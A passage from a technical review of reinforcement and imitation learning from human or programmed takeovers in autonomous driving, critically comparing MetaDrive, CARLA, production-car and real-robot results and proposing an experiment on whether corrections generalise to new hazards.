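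The change of traffic clearly reduced performance more than the noise did. This kind of noise is easy to withstand because it pushes the car in a different direction at every step. If the disturbances are independent, the average of ten in a row has a standard deviation of only 1.6%. A constant bias, such as a steering wheel that always pulls slightly to the left, would be a harder test.

It is less clear that the corrections made PHIL-TD3 robust, because the car also learned from a designed reward that penalised crashes. Wu and colleagues found that TD3 without guidance did about as well in these tests as Intervention Aided RL and HIRL, although it had learned much more slowly. Corrections in general therefore did not make the policies more robust. PHIL-TD3's way of choosing which corrections to replay may have done so, but the 50 drives per test measure chance variation in traffic, not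 between training runs.

Wasif and colleagues tested much larger disturbances by simulating two kinds of attack. In one, an attacker changed the steering or acceleration by up to half its full range for five seconds every 30 seconds. In the other, false laser readings made the car detect an obstacle four metres ahead.

| System | Success, altered controls | Attacked drives with a takeover | Success, false obstacle | Attacked drives with a takeover |
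|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.23 | 85% | 0.49 | 21% |
| HACO | 0.58 | 90% | 0.74 | 24% |
| HAIM-DRL | 0.62 | 74% | 0.77 | 17% |
| RAIL | 0.68 | 37% | 0.80 | 3% |

These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones, because a person was still ready to take over and RAIL's safety program was running. The program affects scores considerably even without an attack. When Wasif and colleagues removed its warning of imminent collisions, success on MetaDrive fell from 0.85 to 0.67. It is also unclear from the paper whether RAIL's training included such attacks. If it did, they would not be new to RAIL.

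The success rates under attack are also hard to interpret because they probably include drives in which no attack took place. With altered controls, HACO succeeded in 58% of drives, but 75% of attacked drives ended in a collision or off the road. Those figures add up to 133%, so they cannot describe the same set of drives. RAIL seems to need less human help under attack than the other systems, but this is mostly evidence about a safety program designed to detect such attacks.

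### Does success in a test mean that the correction generalised?

Suppose a supervisor has repeatedly steered a car away from obstacles, and the car then reaches its destination on 83% of new maps. We can conclude that the car has learned what the supervisor was teaching only if we make several assumptions, some of which are doubtful.

The test drives must include enough of the situations that the supervisor corrected. If cyclists appear on 5% of test drives and the car fails on all of those drives, its success rate falls by at most five points. That is less than the usual difference between two runs of the same method, so a success rate for whole drives can hide a complete failure to learn one correction.

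Success on MetaDrive also does not show that a car learned the behaviour its supervisor taught, because the car can hit something and still arrive. HACO's cars averaged 0.79 safety violations per test drive, compared with 0.16 for the human expert. PVP's best success rate, 0.92 with a gamepad, came with 1.31 violations per drive. Supervisors took over largely to prevent collisions, so these figures are direct evidence that part of what they taught did not carry over. The size of that part is uncertain because the PVP study counts contact with an obstacle again at every time step, so a few long scrapes could account for much of the total. The share of test drives that finish without touching anything would be a better measure, but the comparisons do not include it.

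Something other than the corrections might explain the good driving, and for PHIL-TD3 and RAIL the designed reward is an obvious candidate. HACO and PVP have no such reward, so whatever their cars learned about where to go and what to avoid must come from the human in some way. HAIM-DRL combines human supervision with a penalty that the researchers designed. With this penalty, its cars accelerated or braked harshly on 0.23% of steps in new scenes, compared with 3.8% for HACO. That improvement carried over to new maps at least as well as anything the supervisor taught.

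Li and colleagues looked more directly at what HACO had learned. They placed the car by hand at many positions in four scenes, asked the policy for an action at each one, and coloured the map by the critic's value for that action. Values were low around a merging vehicle and around traffic cones in the left lane. Where the car could pass another vehicle on either side, values were much higher on the right, which was the side the human preferred. At a junction without clear edges, the critic's values still marked a boundary. This is good evidence that the effect of a correction spreads to nearby positions. But they tested only four scenes, all common, and the cones and vehicles were of kinds the supervisor had dealt with in training.

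The theory does not fill this gap. The limit that the PPL paper proves on the car's shortfall compared with the human includes the term

2 U δ_dist / (1 − γ)

where U is again the most that a single action can change the return, and δ_dist is the distribution shift. Suppose that the car spends 1% of its time near a hazard that never appears in the data, and that the data match its driving perfectly otherwise. Then δ_dist is 0.01 and, with γ = 0.99, the term equals 2U. Even if the car learns everything else perfectly, the theorem still allows a loss as large as two of the worst possible mistakes. One such mistake near a pedestrian is enough for a fatal accident.

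### Correcting one hazard and testing another

None of the studies compared here corrected a car for one hazard and then tested it on a different one, which would be the most direct experiment. HIRL's Blocker failed in situations unlike its training data, but it stood in for the supervisor and was not the policy the supervisor was training.

The experiment would not be difficult to run in a simulator. The first hazard could be a row of cones across the lane, which the car has to steer round, and the second a car that pulls out from a side road, for which it has to brake. Two stationary obstacles would be a poor choice, because a cone and a warning triangle may look the same to a sensor that only measures distances. Each supervisor would train four cars, with the same number of steps and about the same amount of human driving:

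1. One car meets only the cones, and the supervisor corrects it.
2. One car meets both hazards, and the supervisor corrects it for both.
3. One car meets neither hazard.
4. One car meets both hazards, but the supervisor corrects it only for the cones.

All four cars would then face the car pulling out, without a supervisor. The researchers should decide in advance which checkpoint to use, and score each car by the share of these encounters that end in a collision. Suppose the third car collides in 60% of encounters, the second in 10% and the first in 35%. Correcting the car for cones would have produced half the benefit of correcting it for a car pulling out, since (60 − 35) / (60 − 10) = 0.5. Repeating the experiment with the two hazards exchanged would show whether corrections for a car pulling out also help with cones.

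The fourth car has met the second hazard while its supervisor did nothing, which methods such as PVP treat as weak approval. If it collides more often than the first car, which never met that hazard, then leaving a hazard uncorrected is worse than never showing it to the car.

A correction could also generalise too far. A car that has learned to steer left whenever something blocks its lane may also steer left when it should brake for a child running across from right to left. The first car would then do worse than the third, and the calculated benefit would be negative. This would probably not show up in a success rate averaged over ordinary maps.

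PPL's training sessions took about 12 minutes each. At that rate, ten supervisors could train four cars each with about eight hours of supervision in total, and the test drives afterwards wouldn't need anyone at the wheel.

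## Takeover data in large driving models and on real vehicles

The supervisors in the MetaDrive experiments trained small networks, and a correction could change the car's driving almost at once. Carmakers are developing much larger models that take in camera images and plan a trajectory, the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. These models first learn by imitating recorded driving. Retraining one takes hours on several processors, so a takeover can't change the model during the drive. The car records the takeover, and engineers later retrain the model on thousands of recordings at once.

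The drawback is that the car repeats a mistake until the next round of training, but engineers can examine a takeover before the model learns from it. They can leave out needless takeovers or work out what an earlier correction would have looked like.

### A program takes over

*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) collected takeovers in CARLA with a program, PDM-Lite, as the supervisor. PDM-Lite drives by fixed rules and gets the exact positions of other road users from the simulator instead of cameras. It runs alongside the driving model and takes over for two seconds if it predicts a collision or if its steering differs too much from the model's.

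TakeAD uses imitation and preference learning, with no designed reward. In each round, the model first imitates all the takeovers collected so far, mixed with its original training data, much as in DAgger. It then learns preferences from the newest takeovers, with a loss similar to PPL's:

−log σ(β [log π(a_h | s) − log π(a_n | s)] − m)

Here a_h is the program's action, a_n is the action to which the model currently gives the highest probability, and β and the margin m are both 0.1. If the model gives a_h a probability of 0.1 and a_n a probability of 0.4, the loss is 0.82. PPL keeps the rejected action recorded during the takeover, whereas TakeAD selects a_n again at every update. Once the program's action becomes the most probable, a_h and a_n are the same and the loss stops changing the model.

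The test was Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes covering 44 types of scenario, such as merging or avoiding a pedestrian. A drive succeeds only if the car finishes in time without any violation, which is stricter than the usual MetaDrive test. Bench2Drive also gives a driving score out of 100, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for each violation. All takeovers came from routes outside this set.

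Over four rounds, the success rate rose from 25.35% to 40.83% and the driving score from 61.82 to 71.39. A fifth round brought no further gain, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the underlying model's inability to tell red traffic lights from green. After one round, imitation alone had raised the success rate by 4.5 percentage points, preferences alone by 7.8, and both together by 9.5. The last two figures differ by only about four routes, so the combination may not be better than preferences alone.

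The driving score also depends on a hand-written rule that presses the accelerator when the car has stood still for 2.5 seconds with no vehicle ahead. Before any takeover training, this rule raised the score from 56.28 to 61.82 but left the success rate almost unchanged.

### Training on the second before a takeover

A supervisor who takes over shows the model how to get out of trouble but doesn't necessarily show it how to avoid trouble. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach both. Their method, TakeVLA, retrains SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that takes an image from a front camera, generates a sentence about what to do, and then plans a path and speeds that fit the sentence.

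PDM-Lite was again the supervisor. It took over for 2.5 seconds when the model failed to brake behind another vehicle, was about to hit something, or got stuck. The data don't include what PDM-Lite would have done in the second before each takeover, so TakeVLA trains the model to write a warning during that second, such as "Stop now to avoid a collision", and relies on the link between SimLingo's sentences and its driving to make the car act on the warning.

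Each of three rounds collected about 50,000 samples, a fifth of them from before a takeover. The model first learned to imitate these samples, then trained with reinforcement learning in two-second simulations of the recorded scenes, generating eight outputs per scene. The reward was the negative of the distance from the program's path, minus 30 points for each step in which the car overlapped another vehicle. As in TrajHF, the algorithm compared each output's reward with the average for its group of eight.

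After three rounds, the success rate on Bench2Drive rose from 64.84% to 73.73% and the driving score from 84.79 to 89.72. Gao and colleagues collected all takeovers on routes separate from the test routes.

Most of this gain seems to come from imitation. In the first round, imitating the takeovers raised success by 3.7 points. Rewriting the sentences and adding the warnings and reinforcement learning brought the total gain to only 4.0 points. The warnings and reinforcement learning also increased the average time to collision with road users ahead from 7.5 to 8.2 seconds. That suggests more cautious driving, but the average can also rise because the car keeps farther from vehicles that were never a danger.

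The share of takeovers in the training data also affects performance, which was best when a fifth of the samples came from takeovers and the rest from the original data. Training on takeovers alone gave the worst results, probably because the model lost some of its ordinary driving ability.

### When should the supervisor take over?

Both methods rely on PDM-Lite's ability to avoid a crash. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) tested this by letting a version of SimLingo crash and then computing what PDM-Lite would have planned at each moment beforehand. A short simulation predicted that 45% of its plans for the last second before the crash would still have ended in a collision. PDM-Lite mostly responds to danger by braking along its planned route, and by then braking is often not enough.

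They therefore built a better supervisor, which can also move up to three metres sideways and, at junctions, slow down without stopping. This reduced the share of failing plans to 31%. The new supervisor also ignores vehicles outside the model's camera view, since the model can't learn to react to vehicles that don't appear in its input.

RoG-DAgger trains only by imitation and collects its data in two separate runs. In one, the supervisor takes over only after the model has broken a rule or hit something, and shows how to recover. The algorithm also labels the two seconds before the mistake with the actions the car should have taken. In the other run, the supervisor takes over when braking would no longer prevent a collision but another manoeuvre still could.

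Zhong and colleagues compared this trigger with three that TakeAD and TakeVLA use. They tested all four on the same recorded drives, 276 that ended in a collision and 699 that did not.

| Trigger | First fired in the last 2 seconds before a collision | Never fired before a collision | Fired in a drive without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering differs from the supervisor's | 39 | 2 | 618 |
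| Model fails to brake | 14 | 3 | 660 |
| Collision predicted at current speeds | 138 | 5 | 416 |
| Braking no longer enough | 180 | 56 | 204 |

The steering trigger fired in 88% of the drives that would have ended without a collision anyway. Many takeovers in the earlier methods may therefore have corrected driving that was different but not dangerous. Takeovers also prevent the model from reaching the dangerous situations it most needs to learn about.

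To test whether this matters, Zhong and colleagues retrained the same model on takeovers collected with TakeVLA's method, but without its reinforcement learning. That method produced about 168,000 samples, more than three times as many as RoG-DAgger, but the model improved less than it did with RoG-DAgger.

| Method | How it learns from takeovers | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
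| TakeAD | imitation and preferences | 25.4% | 40.8% |
| TakeVLA | imitation and reinforcement learning | 64.8% | 73.7% |
| TakeVLA's data collection only | imitation | 65.2% | 67.4% |
| RoG-DAgger | imitation | 65.2% | 73.3% |

Using the better supervisor in TakeVLA's collection method did not help, so the timing of the takeovers probably mattered more than the supervisor's skill. Zhong and colleagues found that leaving out the run with early takeovers lowered success by 7.7 points, while randomly cutting the complete dataset to the same size lowered it by only 1.5. Leaving out the labels for the seconds before a mistake lowered success by 5.6 points, a much larger effect than that of TakeVLA's warnings, perhaps because these labels specify a path and speeds. But each of these tests used a single trained model, and success varied by 1.4 points between training runs of the full method.

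The method did even better on longer routes, where it raised SimLingo's driving score from 22 to 45. TakeVLA's way of collecting data reached 36.

This timing would be unacceptable on a real road. The trigger missed a fifth of the collisions, and when it fired and found a way to avoid the collision, the car still hit the vehicle or person involved in 11% of cases. A delay of 0.3 seconds raised this to 28%. Collisions in a simulator can serve as training data, but a human safety driver has to take over earlier, which means more needless takeovers and fewer examples of real danger.

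### Takeovers by human drivers

Ren and colleagues used takeovers from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, where drivers or safety testers stepped in whenever they saw fit. The car saved the 30 seconds before and after each takeover. After removing faulty recordings, the team had 11,162 takeovers. About 36% involved navigation, such as missing a turn, 34% involved lane changes and 22% involved avoiding obstacles.

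The model on these cars has about 140 million parameters and uses seven cameras and laser sensors. Ten times a second, it proposes 32 trajectories for the next six seconds and starts to follow the one it rates highest.

Copying the drivers' takeovers would teach this model to react late. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a street cleaner 40 metres ahead. It holds its course for two seconds, until the driver takes the wheel 20 metres from the cleaner and steers left. For the first moment, the model is trained to plan what the car did over the next six seconds, which was to hold course for two seconds and then steer left. But it carries out only the start of each plan before making a new one, so it holds course until it is about 20 metres from the cleaner, as before.

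To build an earlier response, the method takes the recorded path from a later moment and moves it to where the car is now. If p(u) is the car's recorded position u seconds from now, the new path is

p(u + Δ) − p(Δ)

where Δ is 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds. With Δ = 1.5, the car near the street cleaner starts to steer after half a second, at a distance of 35 metres. The method rejects a shifted path if its starting speed or direction is too different from the car's own.

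A shifted path may not fit the road. On a sharply curved ramp, for example, turning too early can take the car off the road. The driver may also have had no good reason to take over. The method therefore adds the model's own 32 trajectories and three random variations of each to the recorded path and its five shifted versions, for a total of 134 candidates.

A separate network scores the candidates. Across all the data, it learns to give a high score to the candidate closest to what the car really did, but this counts for only a tenth as much in the six seconds before a takeover. For those seconds, a second term lowers the score of the recorded path relative to the alternatives:

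log(1 + exp(s_rec − s_alt))

where s_rec is the recorded path's score and s_alt is a kind of average over the others. If the recorded path scores 1 and the others average 0, this term is 1.31. If the scores are the other way round, it is 0.31. The term doesn't indicate which alternative is best. The network has to learn that from the rest of the data, which includes the human's driving after takeovers and the car's own uncorrected driving. Like PVP, the method therefore treats a lack of intervention as a sign of good driving.

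The best-scoring candidate becomes the new training target if its score beats the recorded path's by more than 0.1. This happened for 34% of the moments in the six seconds before a takeover. The driving model then learns by ordinary imitation rather than reinforcement learning, so the preferences affect only the choice of targets. When Ren and colleagues dropped the 0.1 margin and the six-second limit, the method replaced 78% of targets and success fell by two points.

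### How good is the improvement?

The test used takeovers that Ren and colleagues had kept out of training. 4D Gaussian splatting turned each recording into a scene that can be rendered from new positions, so the camera images stay realistic when the car leaves its recorded path. To succeed, the car had to avoid hitting road users, obstacles and kerbs.

| Type of scene | Scenes | Original model | Copying the recorded driving | Earlier corrections |
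|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 86.9% | 84.9% | 92.7% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 61.4% | 78.9% | 82.5% |
| Passing an obstacle with traffic coming | 49 | 40.8% | 38.8% | 51.0% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.7% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 47 | 42.6% | 63.8% | 72.3% |
| All | 587 | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

The new model succeeded in 63 more scenes than the original and 37 more than the model that copied the recorded driving. In one scene, a pedestrian stepped into the road. The original model braked at about 2.5 m/s² and hit the pedestrian. The new model braked earlier and harder, at about 3.8 m/s², and almost came to a stop.

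Nearly all the advantage over copying came from the longest shifts. Success was only 75.9% with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds, which suggests that a useful correction often had to begin about two seconds before the driver's own correction. But Ren and colleagues seem to have compared these settings on the same scenes they used for the final score, so that score of 81.60% is probably somewhat too high. They also don't report how much the result varies between training runs.

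The test scenes were new events, but they closely resembled the training data because they came from the same kind of recordings. The paper doesn't mention testing in a city that was absent from training. The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did, so if the car braked earlier than in the recording, the vehicle behind might hit it when a real driver would have slowed down. The listed checks also don't include whether the car took the correct turn, although navigation was the most common reason for a takeover.

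### Learning on real vehicles

A few teams have instead trained small policies directly on physical vehicles, with a person ready to take over. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Learning to Mastery*, on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. Their method, H-DSAC, is reinforcement learning without a designed reward. It uses PVP's +1 and −1 labels but, like C-HAC, learns a distribution of values. Other software converts what the sensors detect into 240 distances, as in MetaDrive, and the policy receives these and the next 30 points on its route rather than camera images.

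Training lasted 100,000 steps. The paper reports this as about two hours, but at ten steps per second it would be 2 hours and 47 minutes of driving. At first the car moved almost at random and the supervisor took over often. By 40,000 steps it could drive straight, though its speed still varied. Around 50,000 steps, the team introduced busier situations with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, and takeovers rose sharply before falling again. After 80,000 steps, the car could complete the route by itself.

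The rise in takeovers at 50,000 steps suggests that what the car had learned on quieter roads did not prepare it for these hazards, although the supervisor may also have become more cautious with people nearby.

The car then completed its training route and, on a second route, drove round an obstacle, passed a stationary vehicle and crossed a busy junction. Li and colleagues don't report how many takeovers the training needed, how many test drives they made or how many succeeded. The test shows that a car can learn to drive on a real road in an afternoon, but not how reliably it then drives.

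The road test of C-HAC, which the same group published four months earlier, may be the same experiment as H-DSAC's. Li and colleagues describe the same two routes, number of steps and situations. H-DSAC's simulation scores are also identical to those of C-HAC's first stage, in which the car learns from a person. Counting these as two independent successes would be unwise.

C-HAC's second stage, in which the car trains with a designed reward, raised the success rate in MetaDrive from 83% to 91%. This took another 950,000 steps and caused about 140 more safety violations. At ten steps per second, that would be about 26 hours on the road, with a collision roughly every 11 minutes unless someone prevented it. The paper doesn't say that the real car went through this stage.

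Peng and colleagues give much clearer results for PVP4Real, the version of PVP for mobile robots that also clones the human's actions. They trained a four-wheeled delivery robot to drive along a corridor using colour and depth images. They also trained this robot and a four-legged one to follow a person in an empty car park. Each training run took 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes. They don't report the number of takeovers.

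Each robot had 20 attempts at each task. In the corridor, the delivery robot avoided fixed obstacles 17 times and a moving person 18 times, and it made all 20 emergency stops. A policy cloned from about 2,000 steps of human driving succeeded 10, 9 and 12 times on the same tasks. Making all 20 emergency stops is a good result for a corridor robot, but a robot that fails one time in ten would still do so 12% of the time.

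In another test, the person walked off sideways as soon as the robot started, which had never happened in training. The policy trained with a supervisor kept the four-legged robot following the person all 20 times, while the cloned policy failed every time. Peng and colleagues explain that the person was rarely out of sight in the human demonstrations, so the cloned policy had not learned to recover. During training with the supervisor, the robot's own mistakes had led to such situations and the supervisor had shown it what to do, so it had probably already practised the recovery.

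### New places and rare hazards

Zhong and colleagues came closest to testing unseen hazards. They used Fail2Drive, a CARLA benchmark that pairs familiar scenarios with altered versions, such as an animal in the road instead of a more common obstacle. On the familiar versions, the model retrained with RoG-DAgger had a success rate of 80%, and SimLingo had 79%. On the altered versions, the rates were 63% for RoG-DAgger, 58% with TakeVLA's data collection method, and 55% for SimLingo.

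The results varied greatly between hazards.

| Altered scenario | Success, familiar version | Success, altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 70% | 80% |
| Road completely blocked by a vehicle | 100% | 80% |
| Pedestrians on the road | 80% | 60% |
| Rearranged construction site | 100% | 40% |
| Wall across the road | 100% | 20% |

Zhong and colleagues report that the car usually braked for animals, although it had never encountered them in training. It also seemed to recognise the wall, but only at close range, and then didn't brake hard enough. Both are obstacles in the road, yet the car handled them differently, so there is no simple rule for predicting which hazards a correction will cover. These percentages are all multiples of ten, so each probably comes from only a few drives.

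The paper doesn't give SimLingo's score for each hazard, so it's hard to know how much the takeovers helped with animals in particular. Training on danger can evidently help with new dangers and still make the car worse at handling harmless surprises. For the group that includes the wall, the blocked road and the pedestrians, a combined measure of driving score and success rose from 31 to 62. For another group, mostly changes that a careful driver could ignore or easily handle, it fell from 87 to 81. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the car had become too cautious near construction sites.

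TakeAD's average driving score also rose from 68 to 77 on a set of CARLA scenes with hidden hazards. The hazards may not have been new to the model, since one of them, a car running a red light, also occurs on the kind of routes used to collect takeovers.

In all three simulator studies, the supervisor was a program that knew exactly where other vehicles were and reacted without delay, so the studies don't show that a model would generalise as well from human takeovers. The campus experiments used a human supervisor, but they were too short to provide much evidence about rare events. If the car averaged 15 km/h, it covered about 42 km in training. A hazard that occurs once in 1,000 km would have had a 4% chance of appearing in that distance.

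Production cars drive much farther and so record rarer events, but Ren and colleagues still leave extremely rare cases to future work and suggest generating scenes for them. They mention another system, World Engine, which creates dangerous traffic situations from recorded drives, with reported improvements on real roads. It learns mainly from those generated situations rather than from drivers' corrections.

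Ren and colleagues did not report driving their retrained model on a road, and all of their closed-loop test scenes came from takeovers, so the tests can't show whether ordinary driving got worse. The failure rate fell by 37% in the test. Suppose drivers used to take over once every 100 km, and the new model prevents 37% of those takeovers. If it also makes a new mistake in ordinary traffic every 200 km, drivers will have to take over more often than before.
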